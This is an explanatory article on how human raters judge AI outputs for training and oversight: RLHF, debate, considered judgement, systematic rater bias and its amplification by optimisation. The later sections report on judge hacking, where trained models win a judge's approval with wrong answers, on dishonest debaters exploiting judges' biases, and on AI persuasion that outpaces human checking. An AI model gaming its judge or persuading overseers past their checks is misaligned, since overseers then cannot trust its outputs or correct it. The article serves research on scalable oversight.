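# Human deliberation in the oversight of AI: how people judge AI outputs, where their judgement fails, and whether it can be modelled

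## Why AI training depends on human judgement

Human deliberation in the oversight of AI is the thinking, research and discussion by which people decide whether an AI system's output is right or good. Developers use these decisions to train systems, by rewarding outputs that people approve of, and to check finished systems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgement from the selection of training data to the supervision of AI agents at work, and argue that researchers have examined its psychology remarkably little. Judging outputs is difficult because people now have no way to verify many of them, such as a long program or legal advice in a field they never studied. Researchers in this area study how people reach such judgements, where they go wrong, and whether more time, assistance or discussion with others improves them. Some are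 now trying to train models to predict what a person would conclude after such deliberation.

### From comparisons to a training signal

A tenant in the UK writes that the landlord is threatening eviction because of a dog. The contract has a "no pets" clause, but when the tenant moved in, the landlord said a dog would be fine. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) put this question and 17 others on property, planning and traffic law to ChatGPT-4o and to UK lawyers. ChatGPT answered that the spoken consent might count as a waiver or a change to the contract if the tenant could prove it. It named two statutes and suggested a housing charity. The lawyer's answer depended on whether the contract also has a clause requiring changes to be in writing. If it does, a Supreme Court ruling makes that clause binding, and the landlord's promise is probably worth little.

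The researchers showed the answers to members of the public, who rated on a nine-point scale how confident they would feel acting on the advice. The 50 people who did not know who had written each answer gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A new group of 78 also gave ChatGPT's answers a higher average, 7.08 compared with 6.82.

Developers train models on human judgements much like these ratings, though nobody trained a model on these particular ones. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022. Developers start with a language model that only continues text, and train it on examples until it answers questions. They then show people a prompt with two or more answers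 and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters in this last step because it can score far more answers than they could read.

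The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives in its standard form. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

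Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over. If most raters choose ChatGPT's answer about the dog over the lawyer's, training pushes its score above the score of the lawyer's answer, and also tends to raise the scores of other answers that share its features.

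The language model, written $\pi$, then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what they want, and a language model that optimises too hard against it ends up with answers that score well by exploiting its flaws.

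These formulas reward raters' approval and contain nothing about housing law itself. Approval tracks correctness only as far as raters can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Lambert lists several habits that make this harder: people favour longer answers, familiar formatting and text that agrees with them, and they give too much weight to an answer's opening words. Models trained on their choices can pick up the same leanings. Information outside the text may also affect ratings. When Schneiders and colleagues told another 50 people the source of each answer, ChatGPT's lead shrank, with scores of 7.42 against 7.30. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, though there is only weak statistical evidence that the labels caused the change.

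A comparison also records only which answer won, not by how much. One answer about the dog might get a vote for reading a little more smoothly, and that vote would count as much as one for an answer that saves the tenant's home. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to prove that, because of this loss of information, training may not get close to the best model even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The result matters most for reasoning, where a good strategy may include going back over earlier steps, and less for instruction-following and safety training, where RLHF became well known.

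Developers have since found ways to use fewer human raters. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check the result, and training rewards the model for passing the check. Elsewhere, an AI model often supplies the comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, attributes the change partly to human raters agreeing too seldom on complex reasoning and coding tasks to provide a clean signal. Lambert, in the version of the book dated November 2026, reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones and that AI comparisons do about as well as human ones in academic tests, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People also still write the benchmarks and establish the correct answers. No program can check an answer to the tenant's question. A judge model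 (an AI model that judges outputs in place of a person) could assess it, but somebody would still have to decide whether the model's verdicts are any good.

### Outputs that raters cannot verify

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has turned this difficulty into a research problem for the Alignment Project, an international fund for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes a model that produces text, code or actions. Each output has a quality that is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it straight away. One or more people say which outputs they prefer, and perhaps how confident they are. The model has more expertise in the task than these people and any AI systems that advise them. Developers use the people's judgements to align the model, and the problem is to design this procedure so that the model ends up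 producing outputs that are in fact good.

The answer to the tenant's question is "knowable in principle", and in England it is public. It has changed since Schneiders and colleagues ran their experiments, because the Renters' Rights Act brought in new rules on 1 May 2026. According to a government guide for landlords, *If a tenant wants a pet to live with them*, the tenant asks in writing, and the landlord has 28 days to reply, needs a fair reason to refuse, and cannot withdraw agreement later. A "no pets" term in an existing agreement no longer applies, according to Harlow Council's *Changes to private renting law (Renters’ Rights Act)*. Maidstone Borough Council's *Renters Rights Act 2025* explains that landlords must also now prove a legal ground in court before they can evict anyone. Both of the answers from 2024 are therefore now poor advice for a tenant in England, and a rater who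 went by how sound each answer seemed would miss this. Even with the guide open, a layperson would struggle to settle whether an old spoken promise counts as agreement under the new rules.

A model can clearly have more expertise than a layperson. Recent evidence suggests it also has more than a specialist on many questions, though this is less certain. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind contract-law students ask, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's understanding, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The AI systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according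 to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, which removes one well-known source of bias. However, the result still rests on preferences, whose reliability as evidence is in doubt even when they come from professors.

AI's lead was narrower in a comparison of accuracy. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) describes a test of legal research in which AI tools averaged 80% and lawyers 71%. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, mostly those that required context and judgement or involved several jurisdictions. AISI's assumption about expertise therefore holds for only some legal questions today, and a rater may not know whether it holds for the one they are judging.

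Training makes raters' ignorance more harmful than it would be with a human adviser. A lawyer's mistakes occur more or less regardless of what the client can notice, but training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that carry out safety research, arguing that optimisation pressure concentrates their remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

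### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* names expertise, cost and time as possible obstacles. Most of the methods are meant to turn a question that the judge (the person who decides whether an output is right or good) cannot answer into easier ones that the judge can. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this amplified oversight and compare the judge to someone trying to grade a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They want feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit, which is one version of what others call a considered judgement.

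The simplest method is to give the judge an AI assistant. The assistant may look things up, answer questions, or write a critique, which is a list of flaws in the output under review. In a critique of ChatGPT's advice, the assistant might point out that the advice does not address whether the contract allows spoken changes. A layperson who could not have thought of that can at least look at the contract.

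In debate, two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would never have found alone. If one debater tells the tenant that the promise settles the matter, the other gains by producing the clause that shows it does not.

In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge for an answer the experimenters assigned it, which may be wrong. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate. If judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, the second debater has added nothing. In open consultancy, the AI presents an answer it chose itself, which is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot.

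Task decomposition splits a problem into parts that are easier to supervise. In the tenant's case, these might be what the landlord said, what the contract says about changes, and which law was in force at the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the post version of the paper on AI safety research, points out that existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. If three sub-answers all assume that the 2024 law was in force, they will agree, but their agreement is very little evidence that they are correct. Shah and colleagues add that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case splitting a hard question would leave the bias in every part. They suggest modelling such errors and correcting for them.

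### Deliberation, and two kinds of thinking

All these methods still require a person to make a decision, which they can make more or less carefully. Deliberation means reaching a judgement through extended reasoning, research or discussion. A single judge deliberates by thinking the question through or looking things up, as when a rater reads the tenancy guidance before scoring the advice about the dog. A group deliberates by discussion and may then vote. A vote without discussion only pools judgements that people formed separately. AISI's list of open questions includes separate questions about whether raters do better with more time to reflect, with a chance to talk before they rate, or when someone pools their answers and gives the confident ones more weight. There is good reason to test these separately, because they affect errors in different ways. Research can supply a fact that the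 rater lacked, and discussion can spread either that fact or a mistake. A vote cancels errors that point in different directions but does not correct an error that the voters share.

The ratings that Schneiders and colleagues collected involved little deliberation. The median participant in the first experiment rated 20 items in just under 15 minutes, or about 45 seconds per item, including reading time.

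Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking that might go on in those seconds. Heuristic thinking is quick and largely automatic, and relies on cues such as fluent prose, citations of statutes and a confident tone. Analytical thinking is deliberate and takes effort, because the person has to hold several considerations in mind and work through them in order. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues connect research on heuristics with the feedback that trains AI. In that research, people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others they prefer, and they often stop searching once something looks good enough. Voudouris and colleagues observe that hardly anyone has applied this research to judgements of open-ended text, so it is still largely unknown how much each effect distorts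 ratings of, for example, legal advice.

Heuristics can also help a judge. People can often recognise a trustworthy expert by tone or crispness without having that expertise themselves, and AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models.

The time a person takes to answer does not show whether their thinking was heuristic or analytical. A housing lawyer may correctly see within seconds that the answer depends on the clause about written changes, while a layperson may spend ten minutes finding reasons for a first impression. Experimenters can record time directly, but they have to infer the kind of thinking. The terms "fast judgement" and "slow judgement" therefore refer only to time, and mean the answers that the same person gave to the same question after little time and after much. If the slow answer is better, the improvement may have come from analysis, but it may equally have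 come from a fact the person looked up.

Slow judgements are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a fairly small contract for preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. A rater who takes ten times as long over each comparison completes a tenth as many. AISI therefore leaves open whether more reflection helps training on balance. It cites work suggesting that people should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that further thought will not help. The tenant's question falls between these, because five minutes with the government's guide would change a rater's verdict on both answers.

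## Considered judgement as the goal of oversight

If reading a government guide for five minutes would reverse a rater's verdict on the tenant's question, developers have to choose which verdict to train on. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that training should aim at what people would conclude after reflection, and that only experiments on people could show how to do this. They wanted psychologists, economists and other social scientists to join a field made up mostly of machine-learning researchers.

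### Why direct answers fall short

Irving and Askell gave several reasons why people may answer wrongly when developers simply ask them which output is better. People have biases, such as favouring their own group, and their quick answers mostly reflect heuristic thinking. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short announcement of the paper, adds that people's ratings of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". People also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law, and some questions draw on more fields than any one person has mastered. Other tasks, such as designing the best transit system, may need more computation than a human mind can manage, even with all the facts.

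The remaining reason is that the correct answer sometimes depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing may be to return at least half, and elsewhere it may be different. A researcher could discover this norm by asking earlier players what a trustee should return, but not by asking what most trustees do return. An outsider could not discover it just by taking more time to think, because somebody has to ask the people who hold the norm.

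Irving and Askell maintain that a right answer still exists in all these cases. They define it as the answer a person would give if they could avoid their biases, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. They call this reflective equilibrium. In moral philosophy the term usually refers to a method associated with John Rawls, in which a person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two agree. A person can reach that agreement while still missing important facts. Irving and Askell's version assumes complete knowledge, so nobody can actually reach it. A considered judgement, made with ample but limited time and information, is the closest a real person can come.

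### From considered answers to honest debate

The argument for training on considered judgements through debate starts from the premises that a considered answer exists and that deliberation moves people towards it. A further premise is that people can follow arguments they could never have produced, so AI systems can do much of the deliberation for them. If so, honest arguments tend to win, and a system that trains to win will learn to be honest. Every step is disputable, including the inference from these premises to the claim that honest arguments tend to win.

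It seems safe to assume that the tenant's legal question has a considered answer, since a court could settle it. The assumption is less safe for preferences. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, examined the similar idea in economics that people whose choices are inconsistent still have true preferences. On this view, an economist could recover those preferences by working out what people would choose without lapses of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Sugden objects that this treats a person as a rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and that psychology does not need such an agent to explain what people do.

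One of Sugden's examples is a choice between snacks that will arrive in a week. People who are hungry when they choose are more likely to pick a chocolate bar over an apple, although their hunger today has no bearing on their hunger next week. Hunger draws their attention to the qualities in which the bar is better. But any choice between the two requires some division of attention, so to find the person's true preference and call the hungry choice a mistake, we would have to know which division is correct. Giving every quality equal attention doesn't settle this, because the result depends on whether we count, say, health and slimness as one quality or two. An outside standard of what is good for the person would no longer capture their own judgement, and picking whichever division reveals the true preference would be circular. Sugden concludes that the influence of context may reappear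 in the idealised choice.

Irving and Askell quote Sugden's phrase about the shell and concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They expect some disagreement and uncertainty to survive any amount of reflection. They think an aligned AI would recognise such cases and either act in a way that is reasonable whoever is right or leave the matter for further human deliberation. A driver whose brakes fail has no time for this, but they think doing nothing is usually a safe option where the long-term risks of AI are concerned. The scheme therefore no longer needs an answer to every question. This does not help much if nobody notices that a judgement depends on context, because if a judge would reach opposite conclusions under two wordings, the person who writes the question determines the answer.

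Even where a considered answer exists, people may be unable to tell whether their deliberation has reached it. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) compares philosophy to a computer that can go back and change its output. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually writes the right answer and never changes it again, but someone looking at the output cannot tell whether another change is coming. A proof settles a mathematical question, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without a final solution.

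This is a practical problem for oversight because checking a judgement requires a standard to compare it with. Suppose a judge decides that the welfare of insects does not matter, reads about it for a month, and then decides that it does. The change of mind alone does not show that the second verdict is better. A reader of Dai's post suggested building a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once their conclusions match one another and those of careful human reasoning. Dai replied that the models could all share an error that nobody had thought to test for. The difficulty is confined to questions that take this long to settle, unlike a question about the tenancy rules, which a rater can look up in an afternoon.

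Reflection could also make matters worse. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, presents an argument that Rawls's method predictably risks error because it starts from premises that people accept without inferring them from anything else, both about particular cases and about debatable principles. If those premises are unreliable, making them agree may only produce a consistent set of mistakes.

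The claim that people can follow arguments they could not have produced is more plausible. In an example from Irving and Askell, two AI debaters advise a human judge on whether to go to Alaska or Bali. One says that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The other answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can see that the objection matters and that the reply meets it, even without having thought of passports before. The debaters also don't have to go through every other consideration. If the first debater is good at predicting which arguments will win, and chose passports over heat or cost, the failure of that argument is evidence that the others would have failed too, though this inference doesn't hold when the debaters are poor.

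*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, expressed the potential gain from debate in terms of computational complexity. In its idealised model, a judge who can make only quick checks and reads a single argument can settle the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much broader than NP. The model assumes that the judge never misreads a step. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out important considerations and that debate in natural language was still only a proposal.

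Real judges misread steps. When Irving and Askell's colleagues tried a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The judge admitted that they could not follow much of the argument and asked for a piece of evidence or a simple claim that would settle it. The honest expert quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that the liar's numbers did not. Every judge who saw the transcript identified the liar.

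The anecdote is encouraging, but Irving and Askell present it only as an illustration. It is hard to know how much of the mathematics the judges followed. The honest expert had also complained that the liar refused to write out a calculation, so a judge might have reached the right verdict by noticing who seemed evasive.

Nothing so far gives honesty an advantage, since people can follow misleading arguments as well as honest ones. Irving and Askell hypothesise that when both sides debate as well as possible, the most convincing argument leads to a true and useful answer. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. This advantage depends on the judge recognising the contradiction and caring about it more than about style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan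 and colleagues (2026) used AI-written debates about detective stories and found that rhetorical tricks such as padding and jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. They gave the tricks to only one side at a time, so the effects might cancel out if both sides used them equally well, but if one side used them better, the verdict would still depend partly on that.

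### Debate as an amplifier

Two judges might both tend to side with tenants against landlords. One is willing to reconsider when somebody points this out, so debaters gain by doing so. The other likes to hear landlords criticised and dismisses any suggestion of bias, so debaters gain by criticising landlords. Training will make the debaters better at whichever tactic works, so debate will make the first judge's verdicts fairer and the second judge's more biased.

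Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier because it improves strong judges and makes weak ones worse. They conjecture that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If voters err independently, adding more of them makes the majority more accurate when each is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is wrong more than half the time. Irving and Askell admit that the threshold for debate is only an intuition, and they do not know which side of it people are on. If the conjecture is correct, debaters would become better both at informing strong judges and at exploiting weak ones as AI advances.

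They also give reasons why the picture might be wrong. There may be no sharp threshold, only a very wide intermediate region, or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify judges, because a person who does well on detective stories could be below the threshold for housing law, and neither they nor the developer would necessarily notice. The example of the two judges also suggests that "ability" may not be a single quantity, since they differed in their willingness to change their minds, which a test of knowledge or reasoning would miss.

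### Superjudges

If the average person is not a good enough judge, some people may still be. Irving and Askell base this hope on research into forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Their success came from particular habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork. For forecasters in general, brief training in probability still had an effect one or two years later. Irving and Askell imagine a similar programme to find or train "superjudges", people so good at judging debates that developers could trust the systems trained on their verdicts.

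Superjudges are harder to identify than good forecasters. An election forecast turns out right or wrong, so good forecasters stand out over many forecasts. But developers want debate for questions without known answers, since they could train directly on the answers if they had them. Researchers would therefore have to identify superjudges using questions with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over to the others. Irving and Askell leave open whether it does. Expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but the ability to evaluate an argument might transfer even where knowledge does not.

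Irving and Askell would prefer to identify good judges without relying on known answers, for example by comparing a person's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. Researchers would still need known answers to check whether this method works, and it could favour people who share the comparison group's mistakes. Irving and Askell also could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, so if superjudges are rare, as the name suggests, training ordinary judges may matter more than finding exceptional ones.

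### What an informative experiment needs

In 2019, AI systems could not yet debate real questions in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. They listed nine properties of a good experiment. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the judge must not know in advance which is which. The debaters should know more than the judge, who would otherwise not need them. The complete argument must be too long for one debater to write out, because otherwise the experiment does not test the exchange between the two. The judge needs some facts to check, so a coin flip that only the debaters saw would not be a useful topic. Debaters who lie should not give themselves away through their tone of voice or slow replies, since an AI would not. There must be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. It is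 also desirable, but not essential, that the task involves known biases and resembles what people will actually use AI for.

It is hard to get all of these at once. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters make their case by drawing rectangles on the image, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. The game has an endless supply of questions with known answers, but it does not resemble realistic tasks such as giving legal advice. A judge can also ruin it by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, which is easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar. Debates between experts are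 more realistic, but most experts have little practice constructing a consistent lie.

Debaters who lie badly are a serious flaw in an experiment because they make debate look better than it is. Developers need to know how judges perform against the best possible debaters, so researchers would have to train the debaters before testing the judges. Language models can now supply debaters in any quantity, and Liu and colleagues' experiment has several of the properties on the list, including known answers, plausible alternatives and specific biases. However, it used only four stories, and the judges, who never read them, could check the speeches only against each other. The models were also told to use particular tactics, and training them to win might have led them to better ones.

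### A mystery and a job application

The detective stories test the idea of considered judgement on a factual question, namely who committed the crime. The correct answer is the story's official solution. For the false answer, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect who received the most votes from readers on a puzzle website. First reactions are therefore a poor guide, at least for those readers. Someone with ample time and the whole story should reach the solution if the clues are sufficient. If they are not, even the most careful reader could reach a considered judgement that is wrong.

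The participants' verdicts fell in between. The participants had read six speeches, which is more deliberation than most raters do, yet they were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order is not evidence about who committed a crime, so a considered judgement should not depend on it. The gap is visible in this case because the verdicts can be compared with the solution.

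For a moral question, Irving and Askell use a hiring study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés. The résumés were randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. The employers' responses represent first reactions. No official solution lists which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name, which gives researchers a partial ground truth. Researchers could show judges otherwise identical résumés under different names, with and without a debate, and see whether the difference shrinks. Irving and Askell think it might, since an argument against a candidate based on their name could come across as obviously racist.

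A judge who rejects every applicant would pass this test, so it can expose one kind of error without showing that the judge's other verdicts are good. The standard that names should not count rests on moral reasons that most people accept when they think about it, so it is itself a considered judgement, though a very widely shared one. If a judge reflected at length and still wanted to count the name, researchers could not refute them by looking up the answer, as they could with a mystery. A practical problem is that judges in a laboratory know they are being studied, unlike the employers in the original study, and may correct their first reaction before the debate begins.

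## Systematic error and protocols meant to withstand it

Employers who reply less often to applicants with African American-sounding names are making a systematic error, which favours the same side each time. A tired rater who clicks on the wrong answer adds random noise, which favours each side equally often. Developers can reduce noise by collecting more judgements, but this doesn't reduce systematic error.

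Suppose each of $n$ raters reports the true quality of an answer, plus a bias $b$ that they all share, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If raters overrate confident legal prose by an average of one point on a nine-point scale, and their scores scatter with a standard deviation of two points, the average of four ratings has an expected squared error of 2, half from the shared bias and half from the scatter. Averaging 400 ratings reduces this to 1.01, but adding more raters can't bring it below 1 because they share the same bias. Majority votes have a similar limit when most voters share the mistake.

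Models can learn well despite random errors in their labels. Image classifiers have learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any single wrong one. A consistent bias does more damage because a model can learn it like any other pattern.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on which judgements developers pool. UK AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs among the causes of systematic error, along with limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. For example, a rater who once had a bad landlord may side with tenants every time. This bias remains if developers pool only that rater's verdicts, but it may cancel out if they pool verdicts from many raters with different histories. Errors from limited attention are probably harder to cancel out, since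 most people skim the same dull paragraphs.

### How training enlarges a judge's errors

A judge who rarely errs before training may err often afterwards, because training changes which answers the judge sees. The RLHF objective, which rewards approval and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

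Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller penalty $\beta$ makes the factor grow faster. Imagine a model that answers a hard tenancy question correctly 20% of the time and obviously wrongly 79% of the time. The remaining 1% of its answers are wrong but very persuasive. Judges approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones, and the reward is the approval rate. The formula gives these results:

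| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Approved by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.03 | 12% | 88% | 93% |

Mild optimisation helps a great deal because it removes the obvious errors. Stronger optimisation makes the answers worse while approval keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the approval rate would think the answers were still improving.

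The reversal occurs only if judges prefer the persuasive answer to the correct one. If they approved both equally often, the persuasive answer would never exceed about 5%. But when the model cannot answer a question correctly, a persuasive error has no correct answer to compete with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) therefore places the risk in models working near the limit of their abilities, where few of their answers are right.

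Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed something close to this with two small language models solving school mathematics problems. Training rewarded each model when a judge model, which had no answer key, accepted its solution as correct. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% late in training. No pairing gained more than four percentage points in accuracy on new problems, and in one with a weak judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about five points, so its lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model made no detectable gain with either reward.

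Some of the errors that got through were simple. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. A person would probably have checked the sum. But people miss other kinds of error, and the same training process would lead the model to make those instead.

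Judge hacking is when an AI wins approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right. It is a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task. Voudouris, Witte and Akata use the term in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which concerns debates that repeatedly break a question into smaller ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the argument that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Judge hacking does not require an intention to deceive. Training makes whatever the judge accepts more frequent, so Wang's model need not have "known" that 31 was wrong.

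It is less clear what makes a judge easy to hack. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also found that a model trained directly on a judge model's verdicts learned to exploit them, and Wang quotes them as saying that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model. If so, judges would have to improve as fast as the models they supervise. In Wang's results, the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly it was eventually fooled, which would mean that using a better judge helps regardless of the model being judged. Wang tested twelve pairings of small models, which are too few to decide between these explanations, and only one included a judge smaller than the model it judged.

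*More Convincing, Not More Correct* recommends that a judge commit to an answer before using the one under review. Doing so would have exposed the sum of 31, but it helps much less when the judge cannot produce an answer, as is usual in scalable oversight.

### Judges under pressure from persuasive AI

Human judges may face more skilful persuasion from AI than they are used to from people. In four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

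The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. Some experts later used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments, but the AI still won. Coached experts tied only with an AI that was limited to human response speed and message length.

A judge is right to be persuaded by an AI that supplies many accurate facts, so persuasion alone doesn't show error. People in these conversations also heard from only one persuader at a time, whereas in a debate the judge also hears from an opponent with the same abilities. But a judge who receives twenty claims in a minute can check very few of them, so the ability that makes AI persuasive also makes its mistakes harder to find. Limiting length is an easy defence, and Carro and colleagues already held their AI debaters to 100 words a turn to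 keep judges' attention. However, a strict limit can also hurt the honest side if the truth takes longer to explain than the lie.

### Tasks without clear criteria

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, considers how such errors could affect AI safety research. In its scenario, AI agents do more and more of this research, and the results feed into an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, the estimate could be confidently wrong, because the research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

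Both conditions are necessary. Nobody can state exact criteria for spotting a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably. There are also no exact criteria for deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a large one, but here experts may disagree or all be wrong. Safety researchers face many questions of the second kind because they cannot release a powerful model just to see whether it does serious harm. They have to rely on indirect measures and judge how informative those are.

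The evidence that experts judge such matters badly is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that the field corrected itself, but argue that safety research cannot count on this process because releasing a dangerous model might be what reveals the mistake. Their argument is convincing for the decision to release a model, but weaker for many of the smaller judgements leading up to it, which researchers can revisit while the models are still fairly harmless. To measure how often reviewers go wrong, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for other people, or finished research projects whose results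 are too recent to be in a model's training data.

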